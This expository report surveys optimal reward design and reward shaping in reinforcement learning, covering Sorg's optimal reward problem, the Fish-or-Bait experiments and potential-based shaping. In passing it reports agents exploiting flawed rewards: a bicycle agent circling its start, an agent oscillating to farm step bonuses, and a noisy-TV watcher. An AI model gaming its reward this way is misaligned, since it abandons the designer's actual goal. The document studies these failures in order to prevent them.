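# Optimal reward design for learning and planning agents: methods, settings and gaps

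## Agents, rewards and the designer's choice

Optimal reward design is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that choose actions to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. Designers usually express the goal as numbers, say 1 for a won game and 0 for anything else, and have the agent maximise them. Optimal reward design does not assume that this is always best. The designer still measures performance by the original numbers, but looks for whatever reward makes this particular agent, with its limited time, memory and foresight, score highest on them. Singh and colleagues posed the problem in 2009 with animals in mind, where evolution selects the reward. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Michigan, restated it for an engineer building a single agent.

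### A world of twenty-five cells

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The "Markov" condition is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and is in state $S_{t+1}$.

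In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto illustrate the model with a five-by-five grid. The state is the cell where the agent stands, and the actions are north, south, east and west. A move that would leave the grid fails and gives a reward of −1. Two cells in the top row, A and B, are special. Any action in A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to A′, at the bottom of the same column. Any action in B gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to B′, two rows down. All other moves give a reward of 0.

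A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The return is what the agent tries to make large, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the fifth step counts for $10 \times 0.9^4$, or about 6.6. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

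The value function of a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. For an agent that moves at random in the grid, with $\gamma = 0.9$, Sutton and Barto give these values:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3.3 | 8.8 (A) | 4.4 | 5.3 (B) | 1.5 |
| Row 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
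| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (B′) | −0.4 |
| Row 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Row 5 | −1.9 | −1.3 (A′) | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

Cell A's value is less than its reward of 10, because a random walker that lands on the bottom row will probably bump into the edge. Each cell's value equals the expected reward for the next move plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next cell. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and most algorithms in the field use it. For the centre cell, the four neighbours average 0.75, and 0.9 times that is 0.675, which rounds to the 0.7 in the table.

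Random walking is a poor policy. The best policy goes to A, drops to A′, climbs four cells back to A and repeats, which earns 10 every five steps and gives A a value of about 24.4. Going back and forth between B and B′ earns 5 every three steps, which is a little worse in the long run.

### How an agent turns a reward into actions

Q-learning belongs to the learning agents, those that improve from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, its running estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it adjusts one entry:

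$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value Sorg uses in experiments. The first action the agent takes in A raises the entry for that action to 1. The next time the agent steps into A from a neighbouring cell, the entry for that step rises to 0.09. Information about the reward of 10 therefore spreads outward from A slowly, over many visits, and an agent with a short life may never benefit from it.

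A policy-gradient agent also learns from experience, but it adjusts the policy directly. In the grid it could hold four numerical preferences per cell, one for each direction, and convert them into probabilities so that a higher preference means a likelier move. Write $\theta$ for all hundred preferences together. The agent acts for a while, computes the return $G_t$ that followed each move, and then changes the preferences by

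$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the move just taken more probable, and the return scales the step, so moves that precede large returns become more frequent. When the reward is almost always zero, almost every update is zero.

Tree search works without any such training. A planning agent has a model of the environment, which may itself come from experience, and picks each action by simulating what would follow. The planner that recurs in the literature on reward design is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced. From the current state the agent simulates many runs in its model. At each simulated state $s$, at depth $d$ in the tree, it chooses the action that maximises

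$$Q(s,a,d) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s,d)}{N(s,a,d)}}$$

where $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulated runs obtained after that action, $N(s,d)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a,d)$ counts how often the agent tried the action there, and $C_p$ is a constant. The square root is large for actions with few trials, so the search concentrates on promising moves without abandoning the others for good. When a run ends, the agent adds up its discounted rewards and updates the averages along the path. Once time is up it takes the action with the best average at the root. It then typically throws the tree away and starts again from the next state.

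Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, in a problem of finite length, the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulated runs grows without bound. In practice, the designer limits both the number of runs and their depth, and a reward beyond the depth limit has no influence on the choice.

### More than one agent

An MDP models only one decision-maker and treats any others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the Markov game as a more general model. Each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. If two agents share the grid and only the first to reach A collects the 10, each agent's return from heading for A depends on what the other does.

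For that reason, there is often no single best policy to aim for. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, and one can be worse for every agent than another.

### Two jobs for one reward

The reward has two roles, which *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) calls evaluation and guidance. In its evaluation role, the reward ranks policies by their expected return. In its guidance role, it drives behaviour, since the agent computes its value estimates from the reward and acts on them. A designer can use a different function for each role. The designer judges the agent by the objective reward, and the agent maximises the guidance reward. The objective return is the objective reward accumulated over the agent's history.

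Sorg's example is chess. The designer wants an agent that wins as often as possible, and could reward it for winning and punish it for losing. This feedback is sparse, so a planner has to search far ahead to find any, and a learner has to work out which of many moves deserved the credit. It might help to also reward capturing the opponent's queen, which happens earlier and more often, even though that is not the designer's goal.

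Sutton and Barto, by contrast, advise rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning, because an agent that also earns reward for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. They recommend putting knowledge about how to win in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

The danger is real, but it arises mainly when a designer picks a bonus by intuition and then trusts it. Sorg still judges a bonus by how many games the agent wins. The designer keeps the queen bonus if the agent wins more games with it than without it, and discards it if the agent chases queens and loses. Whether the bonus helps depends on the agent, since one that could search every line to checkmate would not need it.

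The same thing happens in the grid to a planner that starts at B′ and simulates only three moves ahead. It can collect the 5 at B by taking two steps north and one further action. Cell A is four steps away, so the 10 would arrive on the fifth action, too late for the planner to foresee. The planner therefore goes to B, lands on B′ again and repeats this forever, for a discounted return of about 14.9. Walking to A and staying on that circuit would have returned 16.0. Suppose the planner instead maximises a reward that gives nothing for B and 1 for each step that shortens the distance to A, with the rest unchanged. Still simulating three moves ahead, it now walks to A and keeps returning there. This earns a higher return under the original rewards, even though the new reward omits the value the designer places on B.

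An agent like this one is called bounded, because limits in computation, memory, knowledge or time keep it from fully maximising its reward. These are the agents for which separating the two jobs can help. In similar examples from Sorg, a designer can reward a learning agent for learning, or punish an agent for entering situations that it models badly, so that it stays where its model is good. Sorg assumes throughout that designers know what they want, which is a considerable assumption.

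### The solver and the agent

Sorg writes an agent as $G(R)$, where $R is the guidance reward and $G$ is everything else about the agent, including its algorithm, memory and search depth. The optimal reward problem is to choose, from a set of candidates, the $R$ that gives $G(R)$ the highest expected objective return. The solver is the procedure that makes this choice. In the grid example, the agent is a planner that looks three moves ahead, and the solver was a person working by hand.

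The literature often blurs the two, partly because they can use the same mathematics and run on the same machine. Each agent in the system of Liu and colleagues contains an "actor-agent", which is a UCT planner, and a "critic-agent", which adjusts the guidance reward from experience. The critic-agent is a solver in this report's sense, although "critic" usually means a component that estimates values in reinforcement learning. Its method is called Policy Gradient for Reward Design, but the system has no policy-gradient agent. The gradient changes the reward, and the planner uses the reward to choose actions. A system can therefore learn its reward while its agent only plans, so this report classifies agents as learning or planning by how they choose their actions.

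### Three questions for comparing methods

Sorg sorts the work before 2011 into reward shaping (extra rewards meant to speed up learning, including a well-known form that leaves the best policies unchanged), intrinsic motivation (rewards for curiosity and the like) and exploration bonuses that come with proofs of efficient learning. In much of that work, a person thought up the reward and then argued that it helped or tested whether it did. A solver can instead try candidate rewards and score the resulting agents, or it can estimate a gradient and adjust the reward along it. The choice of method determines how large a set of rewards can be searched, and whether the effort of finding one comes before the agent starts work or during its life.

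The solver's task is quite different for planning and learning agents. A change of reward affects a planner's behaviour at its next decision. In a learner, it first alters the estimates, which alter the actions, which alter what the agent experiences and learns from next, so the effect may only show after a long run. A good reward also has to make up for different weaknesses, mostly shallow search or a faulty model in a planner and mostly slow or misdirected learning in a learner.

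The designer's choices depend on how many agents there are and whether they share an objective. With one agent, the designer sets one reward and evaluates one history. In a team problem, a single objective reward applies to the whole group, but the designer may still give each member a different guidance reward, and Liu and colleagues ask whether this helps the members take on different roles. Self-interested agents already have their own rewards. The designer can add payments or penalties but cannot replace those rewards, and must account for the equilibrium the agents settle into.

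## The optimal reward problem

To choose between two guidance rewards, a designer needs a score for each. Sorg takes the score from the agent's history, the complete record of its observations and actions. An agent $G(R)$ that runs in an environment $M$ produces a history that depends partly on chance, and Sorg writes $M\langle G(R)\rangle$ for this random history. An optimal reward is then

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

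Here $h$ is a history, and $\sim$ means that it is drawn at random from those the agent might produce. $R_O$ is the objective reward. The accumulation function $U$ turns a history's rewards into one number, such as a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum or an average per step. $U_{R_O}(h)$ is the objective return of $h$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the histories that could occur. The search set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the candidate rewards that the designer will consider, and the $\arg\max$ is the candidate with the highest average.

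The guidance reward does not count toward the score, so a designer gains nothing by simply making it larger. The agent may also add up its rewards differently from the designer. For example, a Q-learning agent discounts future rewards, while the designer may care about the undiscounted total.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) had already stated the problem in biological terms. It uses a fitness function $F(h)$ in place of $U_{R_O}(h)$ and draws the environment at random from a set in which the agent should do well on average. Sorg's single environment $M$ covers this case too, because the random draw can happen at the start of the history. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) later applied the same idea to policy-gradient agents, scoring a reward by the return over an agent's lifetime, averaged over tasks and random starting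 policies.

All these versions assume that the objective is right, whereas *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concerns designers who cannot specify their preferences exactly. The agent need not see everything the designer cares about. For convenience, Sorg assumes that it does, but the definition does not depend on this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) keeps the split between designer and agent and allows the designer to observe more than the agent.

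### A guarantee and its limits

Write $J(R)$ for the expected objective return of $G(R)$ in $M$. By definition, $J(R^*) \ge J(R)$ for every $R$ in $\mathcal{R}$. If the objective reward is itself one of the candidates, then one of these inequalities is

$$J(R^*) \ge J(R_O)$$

so the agent does at least as well with an optimal reward as with the objective reward. That is the whole proof. It uses no facts about the agent or the environment, and it holds even when the agent and the designer accumulate rewards differently. A designer can always meet the condition by adding $R_O$ to the candidates. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 article, made it part of the definition.

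The guarantee is only that $R^*$ does at least as well as $R_O$ on average, so the two may tie, and $R^*$ may do worse on a particular run. The guarantee also applies only to $R^*$, which a designer will rarely have. A solver usually tries some of the candidates and estimates $J$ for each from a limited number of runs, so a mediocre candidate can rank first by luck. Testing the winner against $R_O$ on fresh runs would catch many such mistakes. The formula also ignores the computation used in the search, so $R^*$ is optimal even if finding it takes a thousand times more computation than the agent will ever use.

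### Fish-or-Bait

Sorg's first experiment shows that the gain can be large and that the best reward can look very strange. The environment is a six-by-six grid with some internal walls. There is an endless supply of worms in the top right cell and of fish in the bottom right cell. The agent can move in four directions, pick up one worm at a time, and eat. In the worm cell it can eat a worm on every step. In the fish cell it can eat a fish only if it has brought a worm as bait. Anywhere else, eating uses up the worm it is carrying.

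The agent is hungry for one step after eating a worm, satiated for one step after eating a fish, and famished the rest of the time. The objective reward is 0.04 for a worm, 1.0 for a fish and 0 for a famished step. The objective return is the sum of these rewards over the agent's life.

The agent is a Q-learner with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a table that starts at zero. Sorg varied the horizon, the number of steps in the agent's life, from 1,000 to 50,000 in increments of 1,000, and solved a separate optimal reward problem for each horizon. A candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the three hunger levels. Sorg allowed 39 values per level, which makes 59,319 candidates. He searched them by brute force, averaging the objective return over repeated lives.

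For comparison, Sorg also tuned the objective reward by adding a constant $c$ to all three numbers, using the best value of $c$ at each horizon. Adding a constant leaves the designer's ranking of histories unchanged, but it affects how a Q-learner explores. With $c = -0.05$, for example, the rewards become 0.95 for a fish, −0.01 for a worm and −0.05 for a famished step. Eating worms forever is then worth $-0.01/(1-0.99) = -1$, while every untried action has its initial estimate of 0. The untried actions have higher estimates, so the agent tries them.

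The optimal reward still won at every horizon. The guarantee does not ensure this, since not all the shifted versions were among the candidates. The lead was small up to 25,000 steps, rose sharply from 26,000, and settled at about 450 units of objective return after 40,000. The reason is that agents with optimal rewards switched from worms to fish at a horizon of 26,000, and agents with the best objective reward switched only at 40,000. The optimal rewards themselves fell into three ranges:

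| Horizon | Reward for eating a worm | Reward for eating a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

In the middle range, the optimal reward penalises the event that the designer values most, because an agent that learns to fish has too little time left to catch up with one that eats worms. Eating worms is easy to learn and earns at most 0.04 per step, or 1,040 over 26,000 steps. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn, because the agent has to find the worms, carry one past the walls without eating it, and eat in the right cell. To match 1,040 in the remaining 14,000 steps, it has to earn about 0.074 per step, which is a fish every thirteen or fourteen steps.

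With a horizon of 20,000 steps, worms are worth up to 800. An agent that learns to fish has 8,000 steps left to use the skill, and at the same rate it earns about 590. The designer is therefore better off with an agent that never fishes, even though the designer values one fish as much as 25 worms. Under the objective reward, a lucky early catch would raise the agent's estimates for the steps that led to it and lead the agent to make more attempts, each of which leaves it with fewer worms. If the reward for fish is negative, the same catch discourages further attempts. With a horizon below 12,000 steps, the agent has too little time to learn to fish at all, so such a penalty would prevent little.

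At horizons above 26,000, the worm becomes the distraction, because an agent on its way to the fish can eat its bait at any moment and immediately earn 0.04 under the original objective reward. A strongly negative reward for eating worms removes this incentive. The best objective reward can only weakly discourage eating them, by lowering $c$ until the reward for a worm is slightly negative, because it must still give a worm a higher reward than a famished step. At horizons below about 40,000, the best $c$ leaves the reward for a worm slightly positive.

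Sorg found that the switch to fish comes at longer horizons as $\varepsilon$, the chance of a random action, increases. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the six, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has about a 15% chance of accidentally eating its worm on a ten-step trip. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the chance is about 58%. An agent that acts randomly more often therefore needs a longer life before fishing is worth learning, so the best reward at a given horizon can depend on $\varepsilon$.

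### Evolution as the designer

Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. But, as Singh and colleagues point out, an animal's brain produces its own reward signals, and evolution has shaped what triggers them. In terms of the optimal reward problem, reproductive success is the objective return, evolution is the solver, and the animal is a learning agent with a short life.

They tested the idea in another six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The candidates were 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. Over a life of 75,000 steps, many of them beat the best of the "fitness-based" rewards, which have one value for being fed and another for everything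 else. Every candidate that beat it penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Some other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but they rewarded this so strongly that the agent did not eat often enough.

A second experiment had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Even so, the best of 54,000 candidate rewards penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than in most other situations (−0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes during the first half of their lives, and when food appeared they began eating at close to their full rate. Agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth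 opening.

In the 2010 article, Singh and colleagues use these results to question a distinction from psychology. Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when it comes from a specific outcome, such as food, and intrinsic when an activity is enjoyable in itself, such as play. In the experiments, the same search produced rewards for both eating and opening boxes. They conclude that the two kinds of motivation differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success, and point out that even sex only predicts that success.

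The experiments show that a reward for play can benefit an agent, but they don't show that animal curiosity arose this way. The researchers used exhaustive search rather than simulated evolution. They also chose to let the candidate rewards depend on whether the boxes were open, and without that choice the search could not have found that opening boxes was worth rewarding.

The setup separates two kinds of knowledge. Water is equally useful in every life, so the reward can contain that fact, but its location changes between lives, so each agent has to learn where it is.

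### Bounded and unbounded agents

A different reward can help an agent that is bad at maximising the objective reward, even though the agent will usually be bad at maximising the new reward too. The new reward helps if pursuing it leads the agent to behave in a way that scores well on the objective reward. In Fish-or-Bait, the Q-learner learns no faster with an optimal reward, but it spends its limited time on the food that suits its lifespan.

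Sorg makes the role of the agent's limits precise by comparing four agents. Let $\theta$ stand for everything about an agent except its reward. The designer's resources allow only some values of $\theta$, which form the bounded set $\Theta$. The unbounded set $\bar\Theta$ contains every possible way of choosing actions from a history. Each cell of the table below contains the agent with the highest expected objective return that the row and column allow.

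| | Bounded: $\theta$ from $\Theta$ | Unbounded: $\theta$ from $\bar\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward $R_O$ | A | B |
| Best reward in $\mathcal{R}$ | C | D |

Most of the ordering follows from the sizes of the sets. Moving right in the table replaces $\Theta$ with a larger set that contains it. Moving down replaces the single reward $R_O$ with a set that contains $R_O$. A best choice cannot get worse when options are added, so

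$$J_A \le J_B \le J_D \quad\text{and}\quad J_A \le J_C \le J_D$$

B and D are in fact equal. The unbounded set contains every rule for acting, including the one with the highest objective return in $M$, and B is free to use it. D also follows some rule for acting, so it cannot do better. Substituting $J_B$ for $J_D$ gives

$$J_A \le J_C \le J_B = J_D$$

An unbounded agent therefore gains nothing from reward design, and a bounded agent can gain at most the difference between A and B. In Fish-or-Bait, B would fish efficiently from its first step, and no change of reward could improve on that. When the environment varies from life to life, B still has to explore, but it explores optimally. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used an earlier table with six kinds of agent and only conjectured that unbounded agents gain nothing, but the four definitions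 above allow a short proof.

The proof does not show whether C is ever strictly better than A. Sorg claims that C is strictly better in many environments, and supports this with experiments. There is also no gain at the other extreme, where an agent is so limited that its reward has no effect on its behaviour. Sorg and colleagues tested planners with different search depths and found the largest gains between the two extremes.

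The economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people, as Singh and colleagues note in the 2010 article. For someone who fully understood how the world works, a desire to have as many descendants as possible would be best in evolutionary terms. People do not understand it fully, so it helps that they also value food and sex. Sorg takes another example from Samuelson and Swinkels, the fear of snakes, which persists even when a person knows that a particular snake is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal.

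The optimal reward therefore depends on the agent's learning algorithm, lifetime and environment as well as on the task. In Fish-or-Bait, the values of a fish and a worm stayed the same, but the optimal reward changed when the agent lived longer, and the horizon at which it favoured fish changed with $\varepsilon$. A designer who replaces the learning algorithm or moves the agent to a new environment has a new optimal reward problem to solve.

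A reward can still be useful to agents other than the one it was meant for. Zheng and colleagues found that rewards learned with one kind of agent also helped other kinds, even when the environment's dynamics changed. They attribute this to rewards containing knowledge of what to achieve, whereas policies contain knowledge of how to act. Their finding is compatible with Sorg's, since a reward can be good for many agents but optimal for only one. Zheng and colleagues also average over many tasks and starting policies, which favours rewards that do not depend on the details of one case.

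### Improving the agent instead

If the weakness is in the agent, a designer could try to fix the agent instead of changing its reward. The ordering above partly supports this objection, since C never does better than B. A designer who could remove the agent's limits would therefore gain at least as much as any reward could provide.

One version of the objection is that the agents in the experiments were badly tuned. Singh and colleagues largely answered this in their 2009 experiments by trying a range of learning and exploration rates with every reward and keeping the best result for each. The fitness-based rewards still did worse. In Fish-or-Bait, the constant $c$ has much the same effect as tuning the agent's initial estimates. But Sorg's main comparison used a single learning rate and a single $\varepsilon$, and an agent with a better learning algorithm might have started fishing earlier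 under the objective reward.

Another version would do without rewards entirely. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had proposed in 1995 that the designer should look for the best program that a given machine can run. Sorg accepts that this program must do at least as well as the best reward-maximising agent, because the designer is choosing from a larger set, but argues that reward design need not lose anything by comparison. Take any policy $\pi$ that assigns one action to each state, and define

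$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Even a planner that looks only one step ahead will follow $\pi$ exactly, however poor its model of the environment. Sorg extends the argument to stochastic policies and policies that depend on the whole history.

The reward $R_\pi$ is useful only to a designer who already knows $\pi$, so the hard work shifts from the agent to the design of the reward. Sorg acknowledges that a complicated reward function needs its own memory and computation, and that the dissertation does not count them.

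A reward affects behaviour through the agent's own learning or planning, so the same reward can produce different actions in different circumstances, which fixed behaviour cannot do. In the 2009 grid, for example, food and water can be placed in the four corners in twelve ways. A reward that mildly penalises thirst is useful in all twelve, whereas a fixed route between food and water suits only one. Sorg conjectures that this advantage is general and offers a little experimental support.

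The search also requires a lot of computation. At a horizon of 26,000, giving each of the 59,319 candidates in Fish-or-Bait just one life takes more than 1.5 billion steps. With that much simulated experience, a designer could instead train a single agent for far longer than one life and install the finished policy. The objection therefore holds against this kind of search for one agent in one known environment. It is weaker when the computation is spread over many agents or environments, as in evolution, or when the solver needs much less computation than brute force.

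Sorg left to future work the comparison between using computation to improve the reward and using it to improve the agent. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use "weak mitigation" for results like these, which show only that a helpful reward exists. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in their survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, describe later work in which the agent has to divide its computation between improving its reward and planning its next action.

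## Reward changes that keep the optimal policy and changes that do not

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that took it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

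*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses a short road to show how a bonus can change the optimal policy. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 every two steps. Without discounting, it can eventually collect far more than 100 this way.

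### A potential for every state

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the objective reward the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On Klassen's road, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the agent's reward for each step forward and subtract 3 for each step back, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth.

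The same cancellation happens on every path. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum over $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices do not affect its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

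Take a loop of three states, X, Y and Z, with potentials 0, 3 and 6, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. One lap from X earns:

| Move | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.70 |
| Y to Z | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 2.16 |
| Z to X | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6.0 | −4.86 |
| Total | | 0.00 |

If the designer dropped the penalty on the last move, as Randløv and Alstrøm did, each lap would earn 4.86 and endless circling about 17.9. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against concluding that a loop never produces shaping reward, and two of the three moves here do produce it. A lap that starts at Y loses 0.81, and circling forever from Y loses a discounted total of 3. But an agent that stayed in Y forever would lose 0.3 per step, which also comes to 3, so circling has no advantage over standing still.

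The shift is the same for all policies, so their whole ranking stays the same, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent whose shaped return is 2 below the best possible is also 2 below the best possible under the objective reward.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected return from each state under the best policy. The expected guidance reward for an action is then zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise, so an agent that maximized only its expected next reward would act optimally. Designers rarely know $V^*$, but they can estimate it. In one grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and succeeded with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues estimated $V^*$ as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

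### What the theorem requires

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates precisely. Given fixed states, actions and discount factor, if a shaping reward $F(s,a,s')$ cannot be written as a discounted difference of potentials, then for some transition rule and reward function, no policy that is optimal with $F$ is optimal without it.

The converse shows only that the optimal policy changes in some environment, so a particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a bonus too small to reverse any choice leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever its form. The result applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment's dynamics.

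The original proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes much weaker assumptions about transitions. It assumes an infinite horizon with $\gamma < 1$, bounded rewards and a known list of transitions that might be possible. A designer who knows that an agent moves in a grid, but not where the walls are, has such a list. The paper also assumes that if a state has two possible successors, two different actions could lead to them, one to each. Under these assumptions, bounded potentials still give the only additive rewards that preserve the optimal policies for every objective reward in every environment consistent with the list.

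The other half of the theorem, that potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy, may not hold when episodes end in states with nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the first state, despite its lower original reward, whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

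The problem comes from the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which no longer vanishes and depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ sets the potential to zero at whichever state ends the episode. This applies even when a time limit ends it, so the same state can have zero potential in one episode and its usual potential in another that continues past it.

### Shaping as a head start

For a Q-learner, the whole effect of a fixed potential is present before the first step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. One starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives none. Suppose both have the same experiences, and that their estimates have so far changed by the same amounts. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the first learner corrects its estimate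 in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The second learner's reward has no shaping terms, but its estimates are higher by $\Phi(s')$ at the next state and by $\Phi(s)$ at the current one, so its correction is the same as the first learner's. The two tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on differences between the actions' estimates, such as taking the best action with occasional random moves, makes the same choices from both tables.

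For such a learner, putting knowledge into the initial estimates, as Sutton and Barto advise, is therefore equivalent to potential-based shaping. Adding a constant to every reward, as Sorg did in Fish-or-Bait, is also equivalent to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant potential of 5 gives a shaping reward of −0.05 on every step, so lowering every reward by 0.05 has the same effect as starting every estimate at 5.

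The equivalence also suggests that shaping helps less as the agent gains experience, and not at all once its estimates have converged. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate's initial value has a direct weight of $0.9^{22}$, or about 10%, after 22 updates. Its influence lasts longer in states the agent rarely visits, and the initial values of neighbouring states also feed into the updates.

Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find a goal. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial. So a potential that ranks the states correctly can still slow the agent down if it is too low overall.

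These results apply to learners that store their values in tables. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending them to neural networks or to arbitrary learning rules, and Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential improved learning in deep networks, although the constant does not change which policies are optimal. No choice of initial estimates can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes over time, but the sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes if each move uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters.

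### Bonuses for exploration

Designers who don't know enough about which states are good to write a potential can use an exploration bonus instead. A count-based bonus gives more reward for states that the agent has seldom visited, for example $\alpha/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$ so far. A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent when a network that is learning to predict the agent's observations gets them wrong. In Random Network Distillation, a popular variant, the network predicts random features of each observation instead.

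Neither kind of bonus automatically subtracts the reward it added earlier, so either can change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the "noisy TV" experiment, in which Burda and colleagues put a screen of random images in a maze. An agent with a prediction-error bonus stayed to watch the images because they were impossible to predict.

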